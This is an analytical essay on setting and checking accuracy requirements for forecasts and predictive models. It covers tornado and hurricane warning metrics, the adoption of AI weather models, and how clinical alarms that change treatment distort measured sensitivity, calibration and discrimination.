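ICAO recommends these procedures to its member states, but they rank below the standards in Annex 3, and a state that does not follow them has no treaty obligation to report the difference. ICAO moved technical details into the procedures partly because they are easier to amend than an annex, so it could tighten or loosen the accuracy figures with less formality than before.

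Annex 3 requires each state's meteorological authority to make sure that its weather provider has a quality system. ICAO recommends that this system assure users that forecasts meet the stated accuracy requirements, and a note refers to the table for guidance. Under the annex, users are to read a forecast figure as the most probable value, so a pilot should not treat a forecast of 10 knots as a guarantee.

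Local law can go further by imposing a duty. As adopted in 2017, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* says that a provider "shall confirm the operationally desirable accuracy" of its information. The sentence gives no number, and "confirm" could mean either proving the accuracy or merely stating it.

An airport buying an AI forecasting system could still base a real tolerance on the table. It would have to add how many hours ahead the forecasts apply, the confidence required, separate limits for dangerous conditions, and what happens if the system fails.

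### Tornado warnings in the United States

The National Weather Service issues tornado warnings from 122 local offices. It belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which must publish yearly goals and results under a law on government performance. In 2025 the inspector general of the Commerce Department published an outside evaluation of the warnings by Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*. The current goals are:

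- a probability of detection of at least 72%;
- a false alarm ratio of at most 71%;
- an average lead time of at least 13 minutes.

The service therefore accepts that about seven in ten warnings will be false alarms. Taking shelter for half an hour is a minor inconvenience for most people, but the same false alarm rate would be intolerable if each warning led to surgery.

To calculate the detection figure, the service divides each tornado's life into one-minute segments and works out what share of them fell inside a warned area while the warning was in force. A tornado with half its segments warned counts as half detected. The service then averages these shares over all tornadoes in the year.

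Lead time is calculated from the same segments, and an unwarned segment counts as zero. A tornado can therefore have a positive lead time even if the warning came after it touched down. In December 2022, a tornado near Dallas was on the ground for 16 minutes, and the warning came 7 minutes after touchdown. The people it struck first had no warning, yet its official lead time was 2.65 minutes. That figure is the average of 17 readings, taken once a minute from touchdown to the end, of which eight were zero and the rest ran from 1 to 9 minutes.

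Public documents still defined lead time as the time between the warning and the tornado's arrival, which would have given the Dallas tornado a lead time of zero. Bewley and colleagues found that the official method produced an average lead time 0.85 minutes, or 12%, longer than the published definition would have. Readers who compared the results with the goal were therefore misled about what both measured.

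#### One goal met and two missed

Over the 12 years to 2022, the service met its false-alarm goal nine times but consistently missed its goals for detection and lead time.

These results probably have a common cause. In the spring of 2011, tornadoes killed many people in the United States, including in Joplin, Missouri. Research that Bewley and colleagues cite suggests that forecasters then tried to reduce false alarms and waited for stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They issued fewer warnings, so more tornadoes struck without warning and people had less time to take shelter. The results fit this explanation, but Bewley and colleagues could not confirm it.

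In effect, the forecasters raised their operating threshold. Because the three goals are not ranked, local offices could improve the false alarm ratio at the expense of the other two. If acceptance had required meeting all three, the service would have failed every year. Few people would conclude that it should have stopped issuing warnings, because the alternative was no warning at all. A service choosing between an old forecasting model and a new one is in an easier position, since it can keep the old one if the new one fails.

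National averages also hide differences between local offices. From 2017 to 2022, performance varied considerably even among offices with similar numbers of tornadoes. The evaluation could not establish why, though training, experience and staffing may have contributed.

#### The goals ignore a tornado's strength

American forecasters rate tornadoes from EF0 to EF5 according to the damage they do. The service recorded about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022, of which only about 44 were rated EF3 or higher. The goals give each tornado the same weight, regardless of how much damage it does.

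Suppose that in one year the service gave no warning of those 44 strong tornadoes, the ones most likely to kill, but detected 75% of the other 1,356. Its overall detection rate would be about 72.6%, which would still meet its goal.

Bewley and colleagues found that the service has met the lead-time goal for tornadoes of EF3 or higher since 2008, and that weaker tornadoes, which make up 97% of the total, pull the average below the goal. The missed overall goal therefore understates how well the service warns of the most dangerous tornadoes.

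Part of this advantage may come from the way the service calculates lead time. If people receive a warning 10 minutes before a tornado touches down and the tornado lasts 4 minutes, its average lead time is 12 minutes. If it lasts 40 minutes, the average is 30. Strong tornadoes tend to last longer, so their average lead time can be longer even when forecasters issued the warning no earlier.

A separate goal for strong tornadoes would fix the main problem. Only about 44 occur each year, so the service would have to assess its performance over several years combined. It should measure the time between warning and touchdown as well as the average warning time over the tornado's path.

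The evaluation also recommended measuring deaths and economic losses, but NOAA agreed only in part. It pointed out that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone, and that half of those kill one person, so the figures would depend on a few events. Deaths are also harder to interpret than detections and false alarms, because a warning can change how many people die but cannot change the tornado. NOAA offered to test a measure based on deaths internally.

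### How the false-alarm goal was loosened

In the mid-2000s, the service repeatedly missed its false-alarm goal while the goal itself became easier. The figures come from its budget targets, National Weather Service's *NOAA's NWS National Performance Measures* and Department of Commerce's *Appendix A*:

| Fiscal year | False alarm ratio: goal | Result | Detection: goal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
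| 2004 | 70% | 74% | 72% | 75% |
| 2005 | 73% | 77% | 73% | 76% |
| 2006 | 75% | 79% | 76% | 75% |
| 2007 | 75% | 75% | 76% | 80% |

In the budget document, the planned goal for the 2007 false alarm ratio was 74%, but the later tables show a goal of 75%, which the service just met. The permitted ratio rose by 5 percentage points over these four years.

Today's false-alarm goal of 71% is not comparable with the 75% of 2007, because the warning areas have changed. Until October 2007, the service warned whole counties. If a warning covered parts of four counties and the tornado struck one, the service counted three false alarms. It now draws each warning area around the likely path of the storm. The current detection goal of 72% is also not directly comparable with the earlier 76%, because the service now scores each minute of a tornado's path.

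The National Weather Service said it was missing the 2005 goal because, with the technology of the time, detecting more tornadoes meant more false alarms. It added that in surveys, emergency managers and the media had called a higher false-alarm ratio "tolerable" if it brought longer lead times and better detection. This is the clearest public reason for a looser goal, though the statement does not announce one.

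Independent evidence supported the technical part of this explanation. *Evaluation of NWS Watch and Warning Performance* describes a study by Brooks of all American tornado warnings from 1986 to 2002. Detection rose from about 30% to 75%, while the false alarm ratio hardly changed. Brooks concluded that forecasters could not cut false alarms significantly without detecting significantly fewer tornadoes. The original goal of a 70% false alarm ratio was therefore probably unrealistic, especially since the ratio in 2003 had been 76%.

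A White House budget assessment noted that the service worked with emergency management groups to set its long-term targets for lead time and accuracy. This consultation was also appropriate in principle, because those groups understand how a false alarm disrupts a fire department or a school. However, they do not speak for every resident who has to decide at night whether to take children to the basement.

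Calling a higher false alarm ratio tolerable also doesn't show how many more false alarms people would have to accept for each extra tornado detected. Suppose 100 tornadoes occur and each detected one has its own warning. Under the 2004 goals, forecasters detect 72 tornadoes and are allowed up to 168 false alarms. Under the 2006 goals, they detect 76 and are allowed up to 228. The 2006 goals therefore allow 60 more false alarms for 4 more detected tornadoes, or 15 for each extra detection. People might well accept that exchange, but a survey should ask them about the 15 false alarms, because that number is much easier to judge than a change in the ratio from 70% to 75%.

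A change like this is justified if new evidence shows that the old limit would do more harm than the new one, and the people who bear the extra errors have had a say. Missing the goal is not reason enough. The service had a plausible case for accepting more false alarms, since it raised its detection goal at the same time. But its case would have been more convincing if it had published the proposed trade-off before missing the original 70% goal, and had continued to report results against that goal.

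### Hurricane forecasts

For hurricanes, the service measures the distance between the forecast and actual positions of the storm's centre. According to the National Hurricane Center (2026), the official measures are now the average position and intensity errors of 48-hour forecasts for all Atlantic tropical cyclones in a year. The Hurricane Center also forecasts up to five days ahead, but it uses the 48-hour forecast for these measures because emergency managers often need about two days to prepare.

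Unlike the false-alarm goal, the position goal became stricter in the mid-2000s. The National Weather Service allowed an average error of 129 nautical miles in 2004, 128 in 2005 and 111 in 2006, then planned to reduce the limit by one mile a year to 106 in 2011. But its average errors were already below the 2011 goal, at 94 miles in 2004 and 101 in 2005.

Such caution is reasonable up to a point, because some hurricanes are much harder to forecast than others. In some of the past 20 years, the average error differed from the long-term trend by as much as 50 nautical miles, or nearly 50%. The National Hurricane Center therefore warns against using one year's performance to predict the next and prefers to base goals on long-term trends.

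Yearly swings in forecast error also make a single year's pass or fail hard to interpret. A service whose skill has not changed will miss a goal set exactly on the trend about half the time. If the goal is 50 miles above the trend, a service will almost never miss it, even if its forecasts get noticeably worse.

Averaging over several years reduces the effect of unusual years. If the yearly error typically varies by 20 miles, an average over five independent years would typically vary by only about 9 miles. The service could also run a simple baseline method on the same storms and require its own forecasts to be better by a set percentage. A year of erratic storms would then affect the comparison less, because it would raise both errors.

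Before 2010, the position measure left out tropical depressions, the weakest storms it now counts, so an official result from 2005 is not strictly comparable with one from 2025.

An average intensity error can also hide the most dangerous mistake, which is failing to predict that a storm will strengthen rapidly before it reaches land. Several small errors can offset one very large one. The service could limit the share of forecasts that underestimate wind speed by more than, for example, 25 knots.

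### How weather services accepted AI models

Conventional weather models use the laws of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. AI models learn patterns from decades of past weather and produce a forecast in minutes with far less computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its AI model AIFS into regular operation in February 2025. NOAA followed with a group of AI models in December 2025.

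ECMWF and NOAA both justified the decision by comparing their AI models with their physics-based ones. ECMWF reported that AIFS did better on many measures, by up to 20%. NOAA reported that its main AI model was better at forecasting tropical cyclone tracks at longer range but worse at forecasting intensity. Neither announcement gave a numerical limit, set before the comparison, that the AI model had to meet. Both organisations may have had unpublished internal criteria, but outsiders cannot check the decisions against those.

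NOAA's mixed result shows why the criterion should be set before the results are known. The new model would have failed a rule that it must be at least as good on every measure, but it could have passed one based on average skill or on cyclone tracks alone. If the rule is chosen afterwards, people who want to introduce the model can argue for whichever one it passes.

The lack of a published criterion does less harm while forecasters can still consult the physics-based models, as they can at both organisations. An additional model can be useful even if it is weak in some situations, provided forecasters know which. If a service planned to switch off its physics-based model, it would need a much stricter test, especially for rare and dangerous weather.

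#### Record-breaking weather

In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compared several leading AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model had smaller errors at almost every forecast range, even though the AI models had surpassed physics-based forecasting on many standard tests. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew with the margin by which the weather broke the old record.

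The likely explanation is that these models learn from past weather, and a record is by definition outside the range of a place's past weather. Physics-based models have weaknesses too, but their equations still apply when the temperature is two degrees above anything in the archive. Newer AI models may do better, so a service should test the version it intends to use. The finding also fits the experiment by Asch and colleagues described earlier, in which the forecast ranges of three AI models were less reliable for extreme temperatures and rainfall than for ordinary weather.

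#### Why a low average error is not enough

Rare events have little influence on an average. Suppose a service tests two models on 1,000 days, of which 10 are dangerously hot.

| | Error on 990 ordinary days | Error on 10 dangerous days | Average error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2.0°C | 3.0°C | 2.01°C | 2.01°C |
| New model | 1.5°C | 6.0°C | 1.55°C | 1.61°C |

The new model's average error is 23% lower than the old model's, but its error on dangerous days is twice as large. Even its root mean square error is lower, because dangerous days are so rare. A health service that opens cooling centres on the hottest days should prefer the old model.

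Many AI weather models learn by minimising squared error, which rewards forecasts in the middle of the possible outcomes. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town with winds of 30 metres per second or to miss it, leaving winds of 10. A forecast of 20 is always wrong by 10, so its root mean square error is 10. A forecast of 30 is right half the time and wrong by 20 the other half, so its error is about 14. The model therefore learns to forecast 20, a wind speed that will not occur and may be too low to trigger a warning. Models that produce many possible forecasts can avoid this problem by showing both outcomes.

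Location errors have a similar effect. Suppose a model predicts a violent storm but places it 50 kilometres too far east. A point-by-point score penalises the model twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and again for predicting one where it did not. A model that predicted no storm would be penalised only once, although emergency crews would have found the misplaced forecast far more useful.

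#### A test for dangerous weather

A service that tries to solve these problems by scoring models only on days when extreme weather occurred would give a high score to a model that predicted a heatwave every day. The test also has to include days when the model predicted extreme weather and none came, so that false alarms count. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is stronger because they also found that the AI models predicted records too rarely.

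The number of events in a test can also mislead. A single heatwave may break records at thousands of points on a model's grid, but it is closer to one independent event than to thousands. A service should therefore report how many separate heatwaves, storms or floods its test included.

For a flood service, a suitable criterion might require a new model to detect at least as large a share of dangerous rainfall events as the current model, within an agreed margin, at the same false alarm ratio and at least 24 hours ahead. The service would test both models on the same events, from years not in the AI model's training data. If there were too few events to decide, it could run both models and keep basing its flood warnings on the current one until enough of these events had occurred.

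## Measuring accuracy when predictions change outcomes

A storm takes the same path whatever forecasters predict, so a weather service can treat the gap between forecast and measurement as the forecast's error. A flood forecast can change the river level below a dam, because the dam's operators act on it. Suppose a model predicts that a river will peak at 5.2 metres in a town whose flood wall is 5 metres high. The operators release water early to make room in the reservoir, then hold back part of the flood when it arrives, and the river peaks at 4.6 metres. Compared with the measured level, the forecast was 60 centimetres too high. But if the operators hadn't acted on it, the river might have peaked at almost exactly 5.2 metres and flooded the town.

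To find the forecast's real error, the town needs to compare the forecast with the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened if nobody had acted on the prediction. For a river, this is fairly manageable to calculate. The operators know how much water they held back and when, so hydrologists can estimate how high the river would have risen with that water in it. If the estimate is 5.1 metres, the forecast was 10 centimetres too high.

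The town could also ask for a separate forecast for each action, such as 5.2 metres with no early release and 4.6 metres with a release of a stated size. It would then score only the forecast that matches what the operators did. According to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), this removes the feedback if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. In the paper's Covid example, a forecast of many infections leads to social distancing and few infections, while a forecast of few infections leads to no distancing and many infections. No single forecast can come true, but separate forecasts with and without distancing can both be right. However, nobody can directly check the forecast for the action not taken. If the operators always release water before a dangerous flood, the town can check the no-release forecasts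 only through the hydrologists' estimates.

A prediction can affect an outcome only if someone or something that receives it can change that outcome. This can be true of natural events as well as social ones, as the reservoir shows, since a flood is a natural event. The economist Oskar Morgenstern contrasted the two when he argued in 1928 that economic forecasts influence what they predict, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) in *Performative Prediction*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, finds outcome feedback wherever a prediction concerns people. That is too broad, because a sepsis score that no one sees doesn't affect the patient's outcome.

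### Who or what responds

In most medical uses, a person decides how to act on the prediction. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of QRISK3, which estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. A doctor may prescribe statins to a patient with a high score, and if the drug works, such patients will develop the disease less often than the model predicted. The size of this difference depends on how often doctors follow the score. Hospitals and clinics seldom know how often that is, because their records don't show whether a doctor would have prescribed the drug without the score.

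Other systems act on their predictions automatically, such as insulin pumps that stop delivering insulin when they predict low blood sugar. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia* describes the rule in one of them, the MiniMed 640G. The user sets a low limit, and the pump usually stops when the sensor reading is less than 70 mg/dL above that limit and is predicted to be within 20 mg/dL of it in 30 minutes. With a limit of 60 mg/dL, the pump would stop at a reading of 120 if it predicted 80 or less half an hour later. Because such a pump follows a known rule and can log every action, evaluators can tell how it responded. But it responds to every prediction of low glucose, which leaves no untreated cases for comparison.

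*Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia* reports 52 cases, among 10 people, in which a pump suspended insulin because it predicted low blood sugar, excluding those during which participants took carbohydrate. None of the 52 suspensions was accompanied by low blood sugar. Scoring the predictions by outcome would therefore count them all as false alarms, but the suspensions may have prevented low blood sugar in any number of these cases, from none to all 52.

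A randomised trial can at least show how many episodes of low glucose a pump prevents. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps*, a review, describes a 42-night trial of a different prediction algorithm. Among adolescents and adults, glucose fell below 60 mg/dL on 21% of nights with the algorithm and 33% without it. The algorithm thus prevented about 12 such nights in every 100, although the trial can't show which suspensions were responsible. But people over 14 also had glucose above 180 mg/dL on more mornings with the algorithm (27%) than without it (21%). Trials of these pumps usually measure low glucose rather than the accuracy of the predictions. *Utility and precision evidence of technology* found that low glucose was the main outcome in 7 of 8 primary reports on pumps that suspend insulin.

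People may also change their behaviour because they know how a model scores them. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this an adversarial feedback loop. Suppose a haulage company predicts which drivers will crash, partly from how often they brake hard, and the drivers find out. Some keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, so they brake hard less often and crash less. Others take an older lorry without a braking sensor, which improves their scores without reducing their risk.

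Pagan and colleagues distinguish changes in a person's real characteristics from changes in what the model can observe, which matters when applying a tolerance. The model may look wrong because it prompted drivers to become safer. But if drivers avoid the sensor, the model has become less accurate, and the company shouldn't adjust its accuracy estimate to compensate. Hiding some drivers' scores from managers wouldn't separate the two effects either, because every driver would still expect to be scored. The company would need to compare these drivers with those at depots where it doesn't use the model.

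### The same model with worse figures

Suppose a hospital uses an alarm to predict an event in 10,000 patients, and the alarm sounds for 1,000 of them. Without treatment, 400 of those 1,000 would have the event. Another 100 patients have the event although the alarm didn't sound for them. Doctors treat the 1,000 patients for whom it sounded and prevent half of the 400 events.

| | Nobody acts on the alarm | Treatment prevents half |
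|---|---|---|
| Events after an alarm | 400 | 200 |
| Events without an alarm | 100 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 91.8% |

The model is the same in both columns. If the hospital set its tolerance at a minimum sensitivity of 75%, the alarm would pass a test in which nobody acted on it, because detecting 400 of 500 events gives a lower confidence bound of about 76%. The alarm would fail once doctors began to act on it, and under its own rule the hospital would have to switch off a system that had prevented 200 events.

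More effective treatment makes the measured figures worse. If treatment prevented three quarters of the 400 events, measured sensitivity would be 50%. If it prevented all of them, sensitivity would be zero, because the only events left would be the 100 that the alarm missed.

Retraining on these records can turn the apparent decline into a real one. Only 20% of the patients with alarms had the event, so a retrained model would estimate the risk for similar patients at about 20% instead of 40%. If the operating threshold were 30%, the alarm would no longer sound for them. Doctors might then stop treating them, and the 200 events that treatment had prevented would occur.

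### Recovering the true accuracy

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a preprint from June, derive formulas that correct for the treatment. The formulas use one extra quantity, the effect of the alarm on how often the event happens. Call it E. In the example, 3% of patients had the event with the alarm in use and 5% would have had it otherwise, so E is −2 percentage points, or −0.02. The corrected figures are:

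sensitivity = 1 − (share with an event but no alarm) / (share with an event − E)

= 1 − 0.01 / (0.03 + 0.02) = 80%

positive predictive value = observed value − E / (share with an alarm)

= 0.20 + 0.02 / 0.10 = 40%

specificity = (share with neither alarm nor event) / (1 − share with an event + E)

= 0.89 / (1 − 0.03 − 0.02) = 93.7%

The formulas rely on the assumption that the alarm changes nothing for patients who don't set it off. Those patients therefore have the same 100 events with or without the alarm, and all the prevented events are among patients who do set it off. The negative predictive value needs no correction for the same reason.

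E is difficult to estimate. The simplest way is to use the event rate from before the hospital introduced the alarm, but that assumes nothing else has changed. If the rate was 5% last year but would have been 4% this year even without the alarm, the hospital would calculate a sensitivity of 80% when the true figure is 75%.

Ansari and colleagues instead estimate the treatment's average effect on the risk of patients who receive it, and multiply that by the share of patients treated. E is this product for the period after the alarm was introduced minus the product for the period before. Suppose doctors treated 4% of patients before and 12% after, and treatment lowered the risk of the average treated patient by 25 percentage points in both periods. Then E = (−0.25 × 0.12) − (−0.25 × 0.04) = −0.02, as in the example. "True" accuracy here means accuracy under the care patients would have received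 without the alarm, which may include some treatment.

#### How much the correction depends on the treatment effect

The hospital would see the same records if the treatment were useless and the alarm detected only 200 of 300 events. True sensitivity would then be 67%, which is too low to pass. A supplier with a mediocre product therefore has a reason to claim that the treatment works very well. The tolerance should specify in advance where the estimate of the treatment effect will come from, and the hospital should use the cautious end of its plausible range. For instance, if the treatment prevented between 50 and 350 events, the corrected sensitivity could be from 71% to 85%, so the hospital could not conclude that the alarm meets a 75% minimum.

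Ansari and colleagues also calculate how an error in the treatment effect affects the positive predictive value. If the error is the same before and after deployment, the resulting error in the predictive value is that error multiplied by the number of extra treatments per alarm. In the example there are 800 extra treatments and 1,000 alarms, so an error of 5 percentage points in the treatment effect becomes an error of 4 points in the predictive value. They infer that the error almost disappears when treatment is scarce, as in a full intensive care unit, because the alarm can't increase the number of patients treated. But this assumes that the error in the treatment effect stays the same, and it could well change after deployment because an alarm in a full unit changes which patients get the beds.

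#### Simulations

Ansari and colleagues simulated doctors responding to alarms from a published model for hospital patients. At first, the model ranked a patient who had the event it was predicting above one who did not in 86% of pairs. As the simulated treatment became more frequent and more effective, that figure fell to 24%, far worse than guessing, although the model's predictions had not changed.

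They tested their formulas on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians in four scenarios. These ranged from a new treatment introduced with the alarm to an existing treatment that was also being promoted by something else, such as a new laboratory test. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and observed positive predictive value by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true ones in all four scenarios.

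The simulated clinicians were easier to correct for than real ones because, in every scenario, they gave no weight to information that only they could see. A real doctor notices that a patient looks grey or confused and treats that patient sooner. Treated patients then differ from untreated ones in ways that the records don't show, which is the main reason estimates of treatment effects go wrong. The simulations therefore confirm that the algebra works, but not that a hospital could estimate E well enough to use it.

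The method is also limited to yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient or hospital stay, whereas Epic's sepsis model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. It further assumes that the model influences care only through its alarms. If nurses felt reassured when there was no alarm and checked those patients less often, events without an alarm might rise from 100 to 150. Even with a correct value of E, the formula would then give a sensitivity of 70% instead of 80%.

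### When better discrimination means harm

Outcome feedback can also make a harmful system look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and keeps radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit while continuing to treat those who don't.

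As an invented example, suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 25 without it. Before the change, the model ranks a survivor above a non-survivor in 60% of pairs, counting ties as half. After patients with fast-growing tumours stop receiving radiotherapy, the figure rises to 68%. The 15 additional deaths improve the model's discrimination, which is its measured ability to separate survivors from non-survivors.

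van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in discrimination means in a simple setting. The model divides patients into two types, the mix of patients stays the same, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | Discrimination rises | Discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
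| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In each row, treatment changes for only one of the two types of patient. If the gap between them widens, either the patients with the better outlook have improved or those with the worse outlook have deteriorated, and we can tell which from the earlier treatment policy. The radiotherapy example belongs in the top row and the alarm with 10,000 patients in the bottom row, where a fall in discrimination is a good sign.

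In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could gain more than 10 percentage points in discrimination, even without extreme treatment effects. They suggest that outcome feedback may also have affected results such as the poor accuracy reported for Epic's sepsis model. It could have done so only to the extent that staff acted on the alerts.

The table is less useful on a real ward, where doctors usually treated some patients before the model was introduced. Suppose a ward has 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients, and doctors used to give a preventive treatment to half of each group. The model leads them to give it to all the high-risk patients and none of the low-risk ones.

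- If treatment cuts events from 40 to 20 per 100 in the high-risk group and from 10 to 6 in the low-risk group, the total falls from 38 events to 30. Discrimination drops from 68% to 60%.
- If treatment cuts events from 40 to 36 in the high-risk group and from 20 to 4 in the low-risk group, the total rises from 50 events to 56. Discrimination drops from 67% to 60%.

The hospital would see nearly the same decline in both cases, but the model helps patients in one and harms them in the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their table only for checking afterwards whether a model introduced without proper evaluation may have done harm, and they don't claim that it covers cases like these.

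### Does good calibration mean that nothing changed?

In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both on the historical data and after doctors start using it, it has changed no outcomes. Either doctors treat each type of patient as they did before, or they changed treatment only where it has no effect on the outcome. In the example with 10,000 patients, a calibrated model would give the patients with alarms an average risk of 40%. If 40% of them still have the event after doctors start responding, the response has not reduced the number of events.

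This is awkward for a tolerance that requires good calibration throughout a system's life, since a system could meet it by being useless. The result is worth checking outside the simple setting.

The proof in the 2023 preprint of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* assumes that each score belongs to a single type of patient. Real models give the same score to many different types of patient. Suppose 200 patients have a predicted risk of 30%, and doctors start treating all of them. Treatment lowers the risk to 20% for half of the patients and raises it to 40% for the other half. The 200 patients still have 60 events, so the model is still perfectly calibrated, yet treatment has spared 10 people and harmed 10 others.

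A weaker conclusion holds for any number of patient types and any earlier treatment policy. If the mix of scores stays the same and the model is calibrated under both the earlier policy and the new one, the number of events at each score must also stay the same. The hospital therefore has no fewer events in total, though different people may suffer them.

That comparison relies on the past, however, which may be a poor guide. Suppose sicker patients arrive, and 40% of those with a score of 30% would now have the event without treatment. If treatment prevents a quarter of these events, 30% of the patients still have one, and the model looks perfectly calibrated even though treatment is preventing 10 events per 100 patients.

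Small treatment benefits can also go unnoticed in an ordinary calibration check. Among 1,000 patients with a 5% risk, a hospital expects 50 events, and chance alone typically moves the count by about 7. A treatment that prevented 5 of those 50 events would not make the model look miscalibrated.

van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far when they call a model that stays calibrated useless for treatment decisions. Suppose the cancer centre had used its model to stop radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours. Their survival would not have changed, so the model would have stayed calibrated, but they would have avoided the side effects.

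#### Predictions that come true after people respond

A developer can also build a model to match outcomes after doctors respond to its predictions. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of an event without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. Doctors treat more of these patients as the predicted risk rises, from none at 0% to all of them at 40%. If the model predicts 40%, doctors treat everyone, 20% have the event, and the prediction looks wrong. If it predicts 27%, doctors treat about two thirds of the patients, about 27% have the event, and the prediction looks right. Predicting 27% therefore leads to about 7 more events per 100 patients than predicting 40%.

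Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this idea to 1954 work by the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and by Herbert Simon. That work showed that if an outcome responds to a published prediction without sudden jumps, there is always some prediction that will come true after it is published. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is possible no matter how predictions influence the data, but adds that such predictions are often undesirable.

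Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe how a model can score well either by learning existing patterns or by steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. The cancer centre did the latter by accident. A tolerance should therefore specify which risk the model has to predict. For most medical alarms, this should be the risk under ordinary care without the model, the definition Chislett and colleagues use.

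### Finding out what would have happened

Accuracy is easiest to measure before staff see the predictions, when the predictions can't yet affect outcomes. In a silent trial, the software runs on live patients but its predictions are hidden from staff. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends silent trials for checking local accuracy and estimating how many alarms staff will get. But a silent trial covers only the period before use, and patients and treatments change afterwards.

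#### Withholding some predictions

A hospital can keep measuring accuracy by calculating risk scores for a random group of patients but hiding the scores from their doctors. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes such a group and compares it to a clinical trial. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns that patients who received a score but no treatment are not an adequate substitute. Doctors may have left them untreated because they looked well, so their outcomes would make the alarm seem wrong more often than it was.

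Withholding the output can require many patients. If the hospital in the worked example hid it for 1,000 of its 10,000 patients, it would expect 50 events, of which the silent alarm would catch 40. As with the first sepsis alarm, that is too few events to pass a 75% limit. For an 80% chance of passing, the hospital would need about 560 events, and therefore about 11,200 patients without the alarm. Doctors would have prevented about 220 of those events if they had seen the alarm.

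Hiding only some of the alarms harms fewer patients. Suppose the hospital randomly suppresses 200 of the 1,000 alarms, and 80 of those patients have the event. At that 40% rate, 400 of all 1,000 patients would have had the event if doctors had seen none of the alarms. Adding the 100 events that came without an alarm gives a sensitivity of 80% (400 of 500), with a plausible range of about 76% to 84%. Suppressing the alarms lets about 40 preventable events happen. This design again assumes that the alarm doesn't affect the care of patients who don't trigger it.

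#### Estimating the effect from records

Causal estimation uses ordinary records, so the hospital doesn't have to withhold anything. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) sets out conditions under which analysts can estimate what patients' risk would be without the system. The method of Ansari and colleagues is also a form of causal estimation. The weakness of this approach is again that treated patients differ from untreated ones. Analysts can adjust for differences that appear in the records, but *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart-disease prediction in New Zealand, points out that counterfactual predictions depend on assumptions that nobody can verify.

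*DEPLOYR*, a paper on software for running models in hospital record systems, suggests a comparison that needs weaker assumptions. If an alarm sounds only above a predicted risk of 30%, patients at 29% and 31% are almost alike, but doctors receive an alarm only for those at 31%. If 29% of patients just below the threshold and 16% of those just above it have the event, the alarm has roughly halved the risk. This result applies only near the threshold, so the hospital learns little from it about patients with a predicted risk of 80%.

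#### Trials of patient outcomes

A trial can compare patients whose doctors have the alarm with patients whose doctors don't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider such a trial the best evidence that a model is safe to use, and recommend randomly assigning whole groups of caregivers. Otherwise, a doctor who sees alarms for some patients may also start treating similar patients differently. Chislett and colleagues mention a Welsh trial of a model for emergency admissions that used a stepped-wedge design, in which every site eventually gets the model, in random order.

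Such a trial tests what matters most to patients, but it doesn't measure accuracy by itself. An accurate alarm will achieve nothing if nurses ignore it or the treatment doesn't work. If an inaccurate alarm makes staff check everyone more often, it might seem to help.

The hospital can get both answers from one trial if the software runs silently on the wards without the alarm. Those wards serve as the withheld group, so the hospital can measure sensitivity there without feedback. The difference in event rates between the two sets of wards is also a direct estimate of E, which the hospital can later use in the correction formulas. The hospital would have to estimate E again if the treatment or the nurses' response to alarms changed much.

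### Is it acceptable to withhold a prediction?

If a score helps patients, doctors should use it when they can, and a hospital that hides it for a random group of patients knowingly gives them worse care. Chislett and colleagues explain that the usual defence of randomised trials, that experts are uncertain which treatment is better, doesn't apply here. A hospital that has shown its model works no longer has that uncertainty, and it would have no reason to keep a model that didn't work.

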